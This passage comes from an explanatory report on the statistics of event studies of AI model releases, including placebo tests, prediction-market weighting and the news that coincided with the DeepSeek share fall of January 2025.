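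Both tests fail if that distribution changed shortly before the event. When markets become more volatile, a price movement that is now ordinary looks exceptional compared with those in the estimation window. For this reason, standard tests found too many effects during the financial crisis that began in 2007. One remedy is to divide each day's abnormal return by an estimate of that day's volatility before ranking the returns.

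### Many companies on the same day

A tempting way around the shortage of data is to study hundreds of companies on the day of the release. The researcher gives each company i a score xᵢ for its exposure to AI, measured beforehand, and fits

Rᵢ = a + b × xᵢ + δᵢ

If b is negative and significant, the shares of more exposed companies fell further. Finance researchers often use this design to study elections, court rulings and cabinet appointments. With a thousand companies, b can have a very small standard error, but that standard error does not measure how much b varies from day to day when there is no event.

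Cohn, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Past is Prologue*, explain why. On any ordinary day there is routine news that affects companies differently according to x: a rise in interest rates hurts fast-growing companies more, for example. Call the effect of that news n and the effect of the event e. The regression estimates their sum, e + n, and cannot separate them. The usual standard error measures how precisely the regression has estimated the sum. As an estimate of e alone, its variance is

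variance = sampling variance + variance of n

Adding companies reduces the sampling variance but not the variance of n, even if the study includes every listed company in the world.

To test how serious the problem is in practice, Cohn and colleagues ran the regression on each of the 7,811 trading days from 1991 to 2021, for eight common characteristics such as size, debt and capital spending relative to assets. Almost none of these days had an event of interest, so about 1% of the results should have been significant at the 1% level. On average 31.6% were, and for size, cash holdings and the ratio of market value to book value the share was nearly half. A common correction, which allows companies in the same industry to have related errors, reduced the average only to 17.7%. In a January 2024 draft, Cohn and colleagues wrote that typical characteristics were significant at the 1% level on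 more than 20% of all days.

Their best illustration is a lunar eclipse in January 2019. If investors took the eclipse as a bad omen, the shares of companies with heavy capital spending should have fallen relative to others. They did, and the difference was significant at the 5% level. But the relationship between capital spending and returns was significant on 49% of all trading days that year.

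The remedy is to compare the event day with earlier days:

1. Run the same regression on the event day and on each of the 199 trading days before it, always using exposure as it stood before the day in question.
2. Subtract the average of the 199 earlier values of b from the event day's b. This gives the estimate of e.
3. Count how many of the earlier values are further from their average than the event day's value is, and divide by 200. The result is the p-value.

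Comparing the event day with 199 other days makes the 1% cutoff a whole number, since the event day must be among the two most extreme of 200. When Cohn and colleagues applied this method to the eclipse, the effect was no longer significant, even at the 10% level.

The method makes it harder to detect real effects, so the paper also offers a refinement. It uses past returns to estimate which shares tend to move together, and gives less weight to those pairs because they carry less independent information. In tests with artificial effects added to real returns, the refined version detected the effect nearly twice as often at the 5% level as the simpler method.

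The problem is likely to be severe for AI. A company's exposure to AI is related to its size, expected growth and industry, all of which move share prices every day. Any study that compares exposed with unexposed companies, whether on the day of the DeepSeek fall or around the release of GPT-5 or Gemini, therefore needs the comparison with earlier days. But those earlier days include plenty of AI news, so a release that moves prices only as much as last month's chip announcement will not be statistically significant.

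### When the benchmark leaves something out

The market model assumes that, apart from the event, only the market as a whole moves a company's shares systematically. Other common factors exist, such as the difference between small and large companies, or between chipmakers and everyone else. In slides on their research, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, in *Causal inference in Financial Event Studies*, give the error from leaving one out. If F₁ is the market's return, F₂ the return on the omitted factor and β₂ the company's sensitivity to it, then

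error in the abnormal return ≈ β₂ × (F₂ − F₁ × cov(F₁, F₂) / var(F₁))

The term in brackets is the part of the omitted factor's movement that the market does not explain. Suppose a chipmaker's shares move 1.5% for every 1% that chip shares as a whole move beyond what the market predicts. If the government announces export controls on the day of a model release, and this pushes chip shares 3% below that prediction, the market model's estimate of the release's effect will be 4.5 percentage points too low. Studying more chipmakers does not help, because they all share this error.

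*Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) shows when omitting a factor from the market model matters. The resulting error may be large in either direction on a given day, but the daily errors mostly cancel out if a study averages many events whose dates are unrelated to the factors. They do not cancel if events tend to fall on days when the omitted factor moves sharply. In simulations where the true effect was a 3% rise, the market model was wrong by less than 0.1 percentage points on average when dates were random, but by 2.7 points when the dates favoured days with large factor returns, making the estimated effect almost twice the true one.

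They propose replacing the factor model with a synthetic portfolio. The researcher takes a large set of shares that the event did not affect and chooses weights wⱼ, none of them negative, that minimise

sum over days before the event of (R − Σ wⱼ Rⱼ)²

where R is the average return of the affected companies and Rⱼ the return of unaffected company j. If the portfolio tracked the affected companies closely before the event, it presumably shared their sensitivities to every important factor, including ones the researcher has never heard of. Its return on the event day is then the expected return. The argument requires the sensitivities to stay the same and some combination of unaffected shares to be able to reproduce them.

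Two of their applications show when the choice of method matters. On 21 November 2008, news leaked that Timothy Geithner would become US Treasury Secretary, and earlier research had found that financial companies with connections to him gained from it. For companies connected through Geithner's recorded meetings, a simple comparison with all other listed companies gives an effect of 2.0%, while the synthetic portfolio gives 0.4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The connected companies had an average β of 1.43, against 0.83 for the others, and the market rose 6.6% that day and 6.5% on the next trading day, so they would have gained more than the others whoever got the job. The method hardly matters when companies join the S&P 500. For additions in the 1990s, five methods put the one-day effect between 4.6% and 4.8%, because the additions came on many dates and the effect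 was large compared with a normal day's market movement.

*Does the market model provide a good counterfactual for event studies* (2019) concluded that the newer methods were no improvement on the fitted market model. It compared the model with synthetic portfolios and simple comparison groups, using simulations and merger data. This conflicts less with the case for the newer methods than it seems to, because mergers happen on thousands of different dates. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu studied 14,847 mergers and also found that, over three days, the market benchmark and a synthetic method usually differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Over longer periods, the two gave different answers. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu tested both against bidding contests, in which the company that narrowly lost shows how the winner might have done without the merger. The contests gave no support to the market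 model and only weak support to the synthetic methods.

An average over dozens of model releases is more like the merger studies, and the choice of expected-return model should matter little over a day or two. The fall of 27 January 2025 is more like the Geithner case, with one date and large movements across the market. But a synthetic portfolio is hard to build for Nvidia, because the shares that track it best belong to other chipmakers, which were hit by the same news. If 40% of the portfolio were in Broadcom, and Broadcom fell 15%, the expected return would be 6 percentage points lower, and the estimate would miss about a third of Nvidia's fall. Leaving out chipmakers would avoid this, but the portfolio would then track Nvidia poorly.

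### Many releases with overlapping windows

Averaging over many releases removes much of this noise, but their windows often overlap. The two main studies of bond yields handle this with a regression. (A bond's yield is the annual return an investor gets by buying it today and holding it until it is repaid.) Andrews and Farboodi, following an approach of Björkegren's, explain each day's change in the yield, Δyₜ, by how many days the date is from each release:

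Δyₜ = Σ over releases Σ from j = −b to s of αⱼ × [1 if day t is j days after the release, otherwise 0] + εₜ

The coefficient αⱼ is the typical change in the yield j trading days after a release, or before it if j is negative. With 15 days on each side there are 31 coefficients, and adding them up from the start of the window gives the cumulative change.

Claude Opus 4.1 was released on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 two trading days later, so their effects overlap. The regression treats the change in yields on 7 August as α₀ + α₂, where α₀ is the first-day effect of a release (here GPT-5) and α₂ is the effect two trading days later (here Claude Opus 4.1). It can separate the two because other releases, with no neighbour two days away, help to estimate α₀ and α₂ individually.

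The split assumes that effects are additive, so that two releases in a week move yields by the sum of what each would have done alone. It also assumes that all releases have equal effects, so that GPT-5 has the same first-day effect as Grok 1.5. If GPT-5 had a much larger one, the regression would assign some of the excess to α₂, and releases in general would appear to move yields two days later. Andrews and Farboodi accept that their coefficients may mix effects in this way, but consider an imperfect solution better than ignoring the overlap.

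Björkegren's version estimates separate sets of coefficients for open and closed releases, so it allows effects to differ between the two groups but still assumes they are equal within each group. It also includes a constant for the general trend in yields. For 30-year bonds, the constant was 0.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a day, which adds up to about 9 basis points over a 31-day window, more than half of the estimated effect of a closed release. The estimate of the trend is very uncertain because few days in the period lie outside every window.

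### Random dates and shifted yields

Thirty releases are too few for the standard formulas to be reliable. When Björkegren tested the formulas on randomly drawn dates, their 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer only 91–92% of the time. Both studies therefore use placebo dates, which coincide with a release only by chance.

Andrews and Farboodi's permutation test reruns the regression on 5,000 sets of random dates, each with as many dates per year as the real releases. If the real releases show a larger fall in yields than 97.5% of the random sets, the two-sided p-value is about 0.05, because the test doubles the smaller tail probability to allow for movements in either direction. A general trend in yields does not bias the test much, since the random dates pick it up too.

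The test's weak point is its assumption that release dates are random within each year, since labs sometimes release models close together. In November 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Google released GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro within five trading days. Random draws produce fewer such clusters. When releases cluster, one week of unusual yields is counted several times, so estimates from the actual dates vary more than estimates from random dates, and the test may produce false positives too often.

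The time-shift test, which Andrews and Farboodi took from work outside economics, leaves the release dates exactly as they are and moves the yields. It pairs each release date with the yield 1 day later, then 2 days later, and so on up to 199, and does the same with earlier yields. Each shift gives a placebo estimate with the real clusters intact. There are 398 of these, but neighbouring shifts use almost the same data and do not count as independent. The formula for the p-value allows for this by dividing by 200 instead of 399:

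p = 2 × min{(1 + number of lower placebo estimates) / 200, (1 + number of higher placebo estimates) / 200}

This test makes no assumption about how labs time their releases, but it does assume that daily changes in yields behave the same way throughout the period. That would be false if yields were much more volatile in 2023 than in 2025. The test also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to drop every release after 7 July 2025. It is less likely to detect a real effect because it uses fewer releases and makes weaker assumptions about their timing.

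For ten-year government bonds and a window of 15 trading days on each side of the event, the permutation test gives a p-value below 0.005, while the time-shift test gives 0.04. Each test can be valid when the other is not, so a result that is significant in both is more convincing than one that is significant in only one.

Testing many bonds raises the chance of a false positive. Andrews and Farboodi test seven maturities of ordinary Treasury bonds and five of inflation-protected ones. If the twelve tests were independent and releases had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 46%. Dividing the threshold by twelve would be too strict because bond yields mostly move together. Their correction instead compares the largest and smallest of the twelve coefficients in the real data with the largest and smallest in each placebo draw. Each draw uses all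 twelve series, so it reflects how closely they move together. The corrected p-values for the 15-day window are 0.039 with the permutation test and 0.080 with the time-shift test.

### How long the window should be

A longer window gives investors more time to understand a model, and it catches leaks before the release. But noise accumulates with the square root of the number of days. In the Nvidia example, with a residual volatility of 2.8%, this is what happens to the abnormal fall of 16.5% if the shares behave exactly as expected on every other day:

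| Trading days in the window | Standard error | Smallest movement significant at 5% | t for the 16.5% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 5.5% | −5.9 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 7.8% | −4.2 |
| 5 | 6.3% | 12.3% | −2.6 |
| 31 | 15.6% | 30.5% | −1.1 |
| 61 | 21.9% | 42.8% | −0.8 |

In a 31-day window, one of the largest losses of market value in history would not be distinguishable from chance. A study of a single release therefore has to use a window of a few days, even if investors need longer to react. Bond studies can use 31 days only because they average over releases. If yields typically move by 6 basis points a day, they typically move by about 33 over 31 days, but the average over 30 separate windows has a standard error of about 6. That is just about precise enough to detect a movement of 10 to 15 basis points, and the true precision is lower when windows overlap.

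Longer windows also magnify errors in the expected return, and much of the error comes from α. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu found that companies about to join the S&P 500 had been rising by 0.13% a day, against 0.03% for the index. Whether these gains counted as abnormal depended on whether the researchers carried α forward from the earlier period. For an AI company after a boom year, α could easily be 0.3% a day. That adds only 0.3% to the expected return in a one-day window, but about 9% over 31 days. If the shares then stopped outperforming the market, the market model would show a large abnormal fall. Leaving α out could instead make normal gains look abnormal, because the company may really tend to outperform for reasons the model omits.

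Even a very short window may not isolate the effect of an event. Studies of central bank decisions often measure prices over the 30 minutes around the announcement, assuming that nothing else can happen in so short a time. *Identification, Estimation and Inference in High-Frequency Event Study Regressions* (Casini and McCloskey, 2024) shows that a narrow window is not enough to establish a causal effect. Prices are always moving for other reasons, so the news under study must be large relative to those other influences. That is a reasonable assumption for an interest-rate decision, which investors understand at once. But they may learn very little from a model's release in the first half-hour, and the shares took a week to fall after R1's release.

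A researcher can also choose the window after seeing the result. Andrews and Farboodi report results for two windows. With 30 trading days on each side instead of 15, the corrected p-value rises from 0.039 to 0.132 for the permutation test and from 0.080 to 0.150 for the time-shift test. They say that doubling the smaller p-value is a simple way to allow for having tried both windows. For the permutation test, this gives 0.078.

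## Separating the surprise from what investors already expected

Prices move only on unexpected news, so a release that traders largely expected may move prices too little to detect, even if the model is valuable.

### The partial-anticipation formula

Suppose a cloud company's shares would be worth $100 if a certain model never came out and $105 if it did, so the release is worth V = 5%. Traders think the model has an 80% chance of appearing. Ignoring interest and any reward for bearing risk, they will pay

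0.8 × $105 + 0.2 × $100 = $104

When the model arrives, the price rises from $104 to $105, which is 1% of the no-release price. If the lab cancels it instead, the price falls from $104 to $100. For any probability p, the price beforehand already includes pV, so

rise on release = V − pV = (1 − p)V

fall on cancellation = pV

Dividing the day's movement by (1 − p) recovers the full effect, which here is 1% / 0.2 = 5%.

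A model can matter even if the share price is flat on release day, because traders may have already expected the release. Suppose a release would raise a company's share price by 5% if it were a complete surprise, but traders had put its probability at 80%, so the shares rise only 1% on the day. If the shares typically deviate from their expected return by 1.2% a day, that rise has a t-statistic of only 0.8, compared with 4.2 for a complete surprise. With that much noise, a 5% effect will usually be significant on the day only if traders had put the probability of release below about 53%.

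Dividing by (1 − p) corrects the size of the estimate but doesn't make it more precise, because the standard error grows by the same factor, from 1.2% to 6%. The estimate is also very sensitive to p. The same 1% rise implies an effect of 3.3% if p was 0.7, and 10% if p was 0.9.

Comparing open and closed releases introduces another error when traders expect one kind more than the other. If both kinds are worth 5% to a company, but traders expect closed releases with a probability of 0.8 and open ones with a probability of 0.2, the shares will rise by 1% on a closed release and 4% on an open one. A researcher who ignores anticipation will conclude that openness quadruples the effect.

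Lists of releases also leave out models that were expected but did not appear. Suppose traders expect ten such releases with a probability of 80% each, and eight happen. The eight rises of 1% and two falls of 4% add up to zero, as they should if traders judged the odds correctly. A study of only the eight releases finds an average gain of 1%, so a run of gains around releases does not show that AI progress kept beating expectations. Delays are hard to add to the list because they seldom have a clear date. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Google delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because it struggled to meet internal performance targets. Investors may have learned of this gradually over weeks.

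### Date, quality and price

So far V has been a known number, and the only question was whether the model would come. In practice investors form expectations about at least three things: when the model will come out, how good it will be, and on what terms people can use it, meaning its price and whether its weights are open. The reaction on the day is then

reaction = V of the actual release − p × (average V investors expected, if it came out)

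If traders were certain of a release worth 6% to a company and got one worth 4%, the shares would fall by about 2%, even though the model made the company more valuable. A fall on release day can therefore mean that the model is bad for the company, or that it is good but investors expected more.

If investors are unsure only about the release date, their expectations can shrink the market's reaction but can't reverse it. The reaction is scaled by 1 − p, where p is the probability they had already given to the release, and 1 − p is never negative. Björkegren found that bond yields moved in opposite directions around open and closed releases. Different odds of release could not produce that pattern, but different expectations about quality could, for example if closed models tended to fall short of expectations and open ones to exceed them.

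The date is usually the least valuable of the three. If everyone expects a model by the end of the year, investors in August may be unsure only whether it will come now or three months later. At a required return of 10% a year, a three-month delay lowers V by about 2.5%, which is 0.12% of the share price in the example. A 25% chance of such a delay lowers the share price by 0.03%, which is far too small to detect. A delay matters more when investors take it as a sign that the lab is in trouble.

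A surprise about release terms would be the most useful for studying openness. If investors knew a model's release date and quality but expected it to be closed, and the lab then published the weights, the market reaction would measure the effect of the licence. Such cases are probably rare, because labs that plan an open release have usually made one before, so investors would expect another.

### Evidence that news gets out early

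Some outsiders use models before the public does. Andrews and Farboodi list several cases: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before its release; the American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in advance; and the academic Ethan Mollick has described his early access to Google's Gemini Advanced. Some people outside the labs could therefore judge these models before their release dates, though this does not establish that anyone traded on what they learned.

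Prediction markets give more direct evidence. People trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents implies a probability of about 75%. Björkegren notes that a market on the week of GPT-5's release began to rise on 3 August 2025, four days before the release, and that information about the model's quality had been coming out gradually for months. The third of August was a Sunday, so shares could first respond on Monday. A study that starts its window one trading day before the release would miss any response that day.

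Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* reported that Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, put the chance of a release by 10 August at 75%. It attributed the odds to press leaks and to a podcast appearance and online comments by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It also mentioned speculation that large purchases by new accounts came from insiders.

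Later cases make insider trading more plausible. In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 in total, Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The analytics firm Unusual Whales later flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, all on events involving OpenAI, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). Thirteen new accounts had bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled a web browser.

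These sums are tiny compared with the daily trading in Microsoft or Nvidia shares, and the bets were mostly on dates, so they cannot show that share prices absorbed the news early. However, the bets suggest that a prediction market can move before the stock market, which is a problem for any method that matches movements in the two.

Bond yields also tended to move before releases. Andrews and Farboodi estimate that the decline starts 10 to 15 trading days before a release, and Björkegren finds some movement in the last seven. Leaks may be part of the reason, but giving testers access a week early cannot explain a decline that starts so long before release. Overlap between neighbouring releases may also contribute.

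### Weighting by the change in probability

The simplest remedy is to start the window earlier, before the news got out. If p was 0.2 at the start of the window and the model then came out, the window captures 0.8 of V. But a longer window also captures more of the other things that moved the price. Andrews and Farboodi chose long windows partly to allow for leaks, and they accept that their windows probably still miss some. The missed leaks should make their estimates too small.

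Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011), in *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies*, proposed using a prediction market to find out when the news arrived. Each change in the contract's price is a small event of its own, and the effect of the whole event is

V = change in the share price / change in the probability

Their main example is the 2004 American presidential election. On the afternoon of election day, leaked exit polls cut George W. Bush's chance of winning by about 30 percentage points, and S&P 500 futures fell by about 0.7%, which implies that a Bush victory was worth 2.3%. That night, as officials counted the votes, Bush's chance rose by 65 points and the futures rose by 1.3%, which implies 2.0%. A regression on all the half-hourly changes gave 2.1%, with a standard error of 0.5.

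Without the prediction market, a researcher would have had to guess both the window and Bush's prior chance of winning. Snowberg and colleagues tried nine reasonable windows, each with priors of 30%, 50% and 90%. The 27 estimates ranged from −7.5% to 12.8%, and only one was 2.1%.

To apply the method to a model release, take a window of 12 trading days in which the probability of release rises from 0.2 to 1. On nine of the days it does not change, and the company's abnormal returns on those days add up to −1.5%. The other three days, with invented figures, are:

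| Day | Change in probability | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| An executive hints at the release | +0.4 | 2.3% |
| A newspaper reports the date | +0.2 | 0.6% |
| The lab releases the model | +0.2 | 1.2% |

The weighted estimate multiplies each return by that day's change in probability, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the squared changes:

V = (0.4 × 2.3% + 0.2 × 0.6% + 0.2 × 1.2%) / (0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 1.28% / 0.24 ≈ 5.3%

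With a residual volatility of 1.2% a day, the three ways of using these data compare as follows.

| Method | Estimate of V | Standard error | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release day only, divided by 0.2 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 1.0 |
| All 12 days, divided by 0.8 | 3.3% | 5.2% | 0.6 |
| Weighted by change in probability | 5.3% | 2.4% | 2.2 |

Weighting improves precision because it excludes the nine days without news and gives the most weight to the day with the most news. Here that was the day of the hint, which an ordinary event study would treat as part of normal trading.

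Averaging over many events does not remove the need for good probabilities. For presidential elections from 1928 to 1996, treating every race as a coin toss gave an estimated 1.3% gain from a Republican victory, which was not statistically significant. Using the betting odds of the time raised the estimate to 3.0%, significant at the 5% level. A study that averages 30 model releases without any probabilities has a similar weakness.

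This method can mislead because share prices and probabilities can move together for other reasons. Over the whole 2004 campaign, a regression of the S&P 500 on Bush's chances gave an effect as high as 24%, about ten times the election-night figure, because a strong economy raised both. Snowberg and colleagues preferred election night because people had already voted, so the market could no longer affect the result. Model releases have no comparable moment. If a lab secures a large supply of chips, its next model becomes more likely to arrive on time and Nvidia's shares may rise, though the model caused neither. Researchers can reduce this risk by using only the hours around a leak or an announcement, provided the share price and the probability both respond within those hours.

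### Which contracts are usable

The method needs contracts that many people trade and that pay out on the outcome whose value is being estimated. The best candidate so far is probably the contract on GPT-5's release by 10 August 2025, which had $3 million of trading by 1,481 traders, according to the data site Struct. But it paid out on any public release, however good or bad the model, so its price reflected only the date. Its probability cannot be used as p in the formula if V means the model's whole value. Dividing a share movement by 0.25 because traders thought a release by 10 August was 75% likely would give the value of having GPT-5 by then instead of later, which is small.

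Other contracts pay out on rankings, usually on which company has the highest-rated model on Arena's text leaderboard at the end of a month. These come closer to measuring a model's quality, but only relative to its rivals. In DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model*, Google had a 97.25% chance of leading in November 2026, and another strong Gemini model had just joined the top of the table. Even an excellent new Google model could hardly have raised the contract's price further.

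| Contract | Size or price | What it pays out on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 public by 10 August 2025 | $3 million traded, 1,481 traders | Date |
| Best model, November 2026 | About $1.95 million traded on two exchanges | Rank |
| Meituan has best model, January 2026 | $258,000 or $7.5 million traded, depending on the source | Rank |
| xAI has best model, December 2026 | $1,000 traded in a day | Rank |
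| Best coding model, end of 2026 | Anthropic near 60 cents, no bids for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu | Rank |

Accrue and Struct report different trading volumes for Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. The figures would match if Accrue counted each contract at its $1 payout and Struct counted what buyers paid, about three cents on average. Reported volumes are therefore a poor guide to liquidity, especially for contracts on unlikely outcomes. Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* shows the xAI contract trading at three cents, with so little activity that a single modest order could have moved the price.

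Even when ranking prices respond to a release, the change can be too small to use. Meta's chance of having the month's best model rose from about 1.5% to 3.5% in October 2026 after it released its Muse Wonder models, according to 吳 (2026), in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*. If holding first place were worth 3% to Meta's shares, a rise of two percentage points would move them by 0.06%. Some changes are larger, such as when xAI's chance of finishing 2025 with the best model reached 35% for two weeks in March 2025. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* linked this to Grok 3, but Grok 3 had come out in mid-February, so the timing does not closely match the release.

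Prices on thinly traded contracts may also be wrong. When traders on the exchange Kalshi gave Anthropic a nearly 60% chance of having the best coding model at the end of 2026, a panel of eight experts gave it 35% and put OpenAI slightly ahead, 商傳媒 reported. The lack of bids on the Chinese companies is a more serious problem for comparing open and closed releases, since labs such as DeepSeek and Alibaba account for many of the open releases.

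Date contracts on the most awaited models are therefore liquid enough to measure daily price changes, and perhaps hourly ones near the deadline. The monthly ranking contracts are usable for the two or three leading companies while the race is close. None of these contracts pays out on a model's absolute quality, price or licence. Exchanges list contracts on models people are already waiting for, so the most surprising releases are the least likely to have one.

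### What option prices can add

An option is the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a set date. Options cost more when traders expect large movements, so their prices imply how volatile traders expect the share to be until the options expire. If a lab has announced a release date, comparing the prices of options that expire before and after it shows how large a movement traders expect that day.

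Suppose options that expire in five trading days, before a model release, imply a volatility of 2% a day, and options that expire in ten trading days, after the release, imply an average of 2.4% a day. Daily variances add up, so the second five days have a total variance of 10 × 2.4² − 5 × 2² = 37.6. Four ordinary days account for 4 × 2² = 16 of this, which leaves 21.6 for the release day. The square root gives an expected move of about 4.6%. If the shares then moved by 1%, the release was less of a surprise than traders had allowed for.

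Researchers can also combine option prices with prediction-market odds. If traders learn on a known day whether a model is coming, the partial-anticipation formula implies that the standard deviation of that day's price movement is V × √(p(1 − p)), where p is the prediction market's probability of a release and V is the size of its full effect. If p is 0.8 and options imply a movement of 2%, V is 5%. In principle, a researcher could calculate the size of the effect before the release, but not its direction.

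Labs often release models with little notice, and an option price reflects everything that might move the stock that day, including the company's quarterly results. Option sellers also charge for risk, so the price movements that options imply tend to be larger than the actual ones. The two bond studies use options only through the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by S&P 500 options. The VIX covers the whole market over the next 30 days, so it cannot isolate what traders expected of one model.

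### Revisions in forecasts

Prediction markets and options can help measure what investors expected. To judge whether a release was better or worse news than expected, Andrews and Farboodi used a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when the first "general" AI system will be publicly known. To qualify, a single system must control a robot, do well on several tests of knowledge, and pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human.

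For each release, the study compared the median forecast date 15 trading days before with the one 15 trading days after. The date moved closer for 17 releases, which it labelled faster than expected, and further away for 13, which it labelled slower. Bond yields fell mainly around the faster group.

The labels are rough. Forecasters who aren't risking money may take weeks to update, which is a reason to use a long window, but over 31 trading days they also respond to other AI news, including neighbouring releases. The labels treat a one-day revision the same as a one-year revision, although Andrews and Farboodi also ran a test that ranks revisions by size. A forecast about general AI also does not measure how a model will affect a cloud company's profits. For example, a cheap open model could change the demand for chips without changing the forecast.

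The "slower" releases may not have been bad news. Andrews and Farboodi checked them against another Metaculus question, on whether human-level AI will exist before 2040. The probability rose around three of the 13 slower releases and fell around one, with an average gain of 0.5 percentage points. It rose around seven of the 17 faster releases and fell around one, with an average gain of 1.3 points. The difference comes almost entirely from 2022 and 2023, because by the autumn of 2023 the probability was already above 95% and had little room to rise.

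In Björkegren's longer list, forecasts shifted in much the same way around open and closed releases, so Metaculus users did not find one kind consistently more surprising. This counts somewhat against the idea that yields moved in opposite directions because closed models disappointed investors and open ones pleased them. The evidence is weak, because bond traders may have had quite different expectations from Metaculus users.

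## Other news in the same days

The price movement around a model release reflects everything investors learned in those days, and the model may account for only a small part of it. Other news that moves the same prices in the same window is called a concurrent shock. How much it distorts the estimated effect of the release depends on when the news broke and whether such news tends to coincide with model releases.

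### 20 to 31 January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 at the start of an unusually busy fortnight for news. The table lists the main items and whether each could have moved chip shares on 27 January, the day they fell.

| Date | News | Could it have moved chip shares on the 27th? |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 20 | DeepSeek releases R1. Donald Trump takes office. Public holiday in the US | R1 yes, if investors needed a week to understand it. The inauguration hardly, after four days of trading |
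| Tue 21 | OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres | Only upwards |
| Fri 24 | Mark Zuckerberg says Meta will invest at least $60 billion in 2025 | Only upwards |
| Sun 26 | Trump threatens Colombia with tariffs, then drops the threat | Slightly, through the whole market |
| Mon 27 | DeepSeek's app passes ChatGPT in Apple's American store. Trump promises tariffs on imported chips | The app yes. The tariffs only if the news came before the close |
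| Tue 28 | Technology shares recover part of their loss | No |
| Wed 29 | The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, leaves interest rates unchanged. Microsoft, Meta and Tesla report results | Only through caution beforehand |
| Thu 30 | Apple reports results | Only through caution beforehand |
| Fri 31 | The White House confirms tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China from the next day | No |

Stargate and Meta's plan both meant more chip purchases, so neither explains a fall in share prices, but they make the fall harder to measure. Microsoft's shares had risen the week before on news of AI infrastructure investment, according to Morningstar's *AI stock rout*. If Stargate raised a company's shares by 4% and DeepSeek then lowered them by 6%, a window from R1's release to 27 January would show a fall of only about 2%.

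The tariff threat is the most serious rival explanation. Radio Free Asia's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on Taiwan’s microchip industry* (2025) reported that Trump spoke of tariffs of up to 100% on chips from Taiwan, which makes about 90% of the world's most advanced ones. Neither that report nor HuffPost's *Trump Vows To Put Tariffs On Computer Chips, Drugs, Steel And Aluminum* (2025) gives the hour of the speech, but a HuffPost photo caption places it at a dinner for House Republicans in Florida. The New York exchanges close at 4 pm, so investors probably could not trade on it there until Tuesday. The Nasdaq index rose 2.03% that day, according to NBC Miami (2025), and this rebound obscures any harm from the threat.

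The timing also suggests that the tariffs did not cause the fall. Fortune's *DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership* (2025) reported that Nvidia was already down more than 5% on an off-exchange trading system during Monday's session in Asia, when it was Sunday night in New York. Before the American exchanges opened, Nukta's *Nasdaq futures tumble as China's AI push rattles Big Tech* put the fall at 6.9%, The Standard's *Wall St set to open sharply lower as China* at 11.4%, Kitco's *Nasdaq futures slump as China's AI push rattles Big Tech* (2025) at 12.3%, and the broker TradeZero's newsletter *Nvidia falls 14% in premarket trading* (2025) at 14%. The shares were still down 14% at 11:17 a.m. and closed down 16.9%, according to AP's *Tech stocks tank as Chinese competitor threatens to upend the AI frenzy* (2025). Unless a recovery hid its effect, news that broke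 after the opening bell accounts for about three of the 17 percentage points.

Timing is much less help with news that broke while the exchanges were closed. Monday's opening price reflected all the news from the 65 hours since Friday's close, including the quarrel with Colombia.

Researchers also cannot use timing to separate the effects of the different things investors learned about DeepSeek. By the time Asian markets were trading on Monday, R1 was a week old and the app was at the top of Apple's rankings. The figure that caused the most alarm, a cost of less than $6 million, was for the model DeepSeek had launched in late December, as NBC Connecticut noted. The fall may have been a response to that month-old figure, R1's quality, the app's popularity or other investors' selling. All four reached the market together, so calling the fall the effect of R1's release is a simplification.

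The apparent direction of an effect can depend on the time at which prices are measured. Kitco reported Meta down 4.7% and Microsoft down 5.8% before the opening, but Meta closed 1.9% higher and Microsoft only 2.1% lower. DeepSeek therefore appears to have hurt Meta if a researcher uses the pre-opening price, but to have helped it if they use the close. The closing price is probably the better guide, since investors had had time to consider that cheaper models might help a company that buys chips, but it also reflects other news from that day.

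### GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-4 on Tuesday 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Investors rushed into government bonds and stopped expecting further large rises in interest rates, so yields dropped sharply. On the morning of the release, the US government published its inflation figures for February. Credit Suisse's shares plunged the next day, UBS agreed to buy the bank on 19 March, and the Federal Reserve raised rates on 22 March. A window of 15 trading days on each side of the release includes all of these events, and even a one-day window includes the inflation figures, so nobody can measure the effect of GPT-4 from bond yields that month.

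Google released Gemini 3 Pro on Tuesday 18 November 2025. The same day, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced that Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, and that Microsoft and Nvidia would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia published its quarterly results on Wednesday evening, after the close. A share-price window covering Tuesday and Wednesday therefore excludes the reaction to the results but includes trading in anticipation of them. A window that runs for five more trading days includes both. Google trains Gemini on chips of its own design, so a strong Gemini could lower Nvidia's shares while strong results raised them, and the longer window would show only the net effect.

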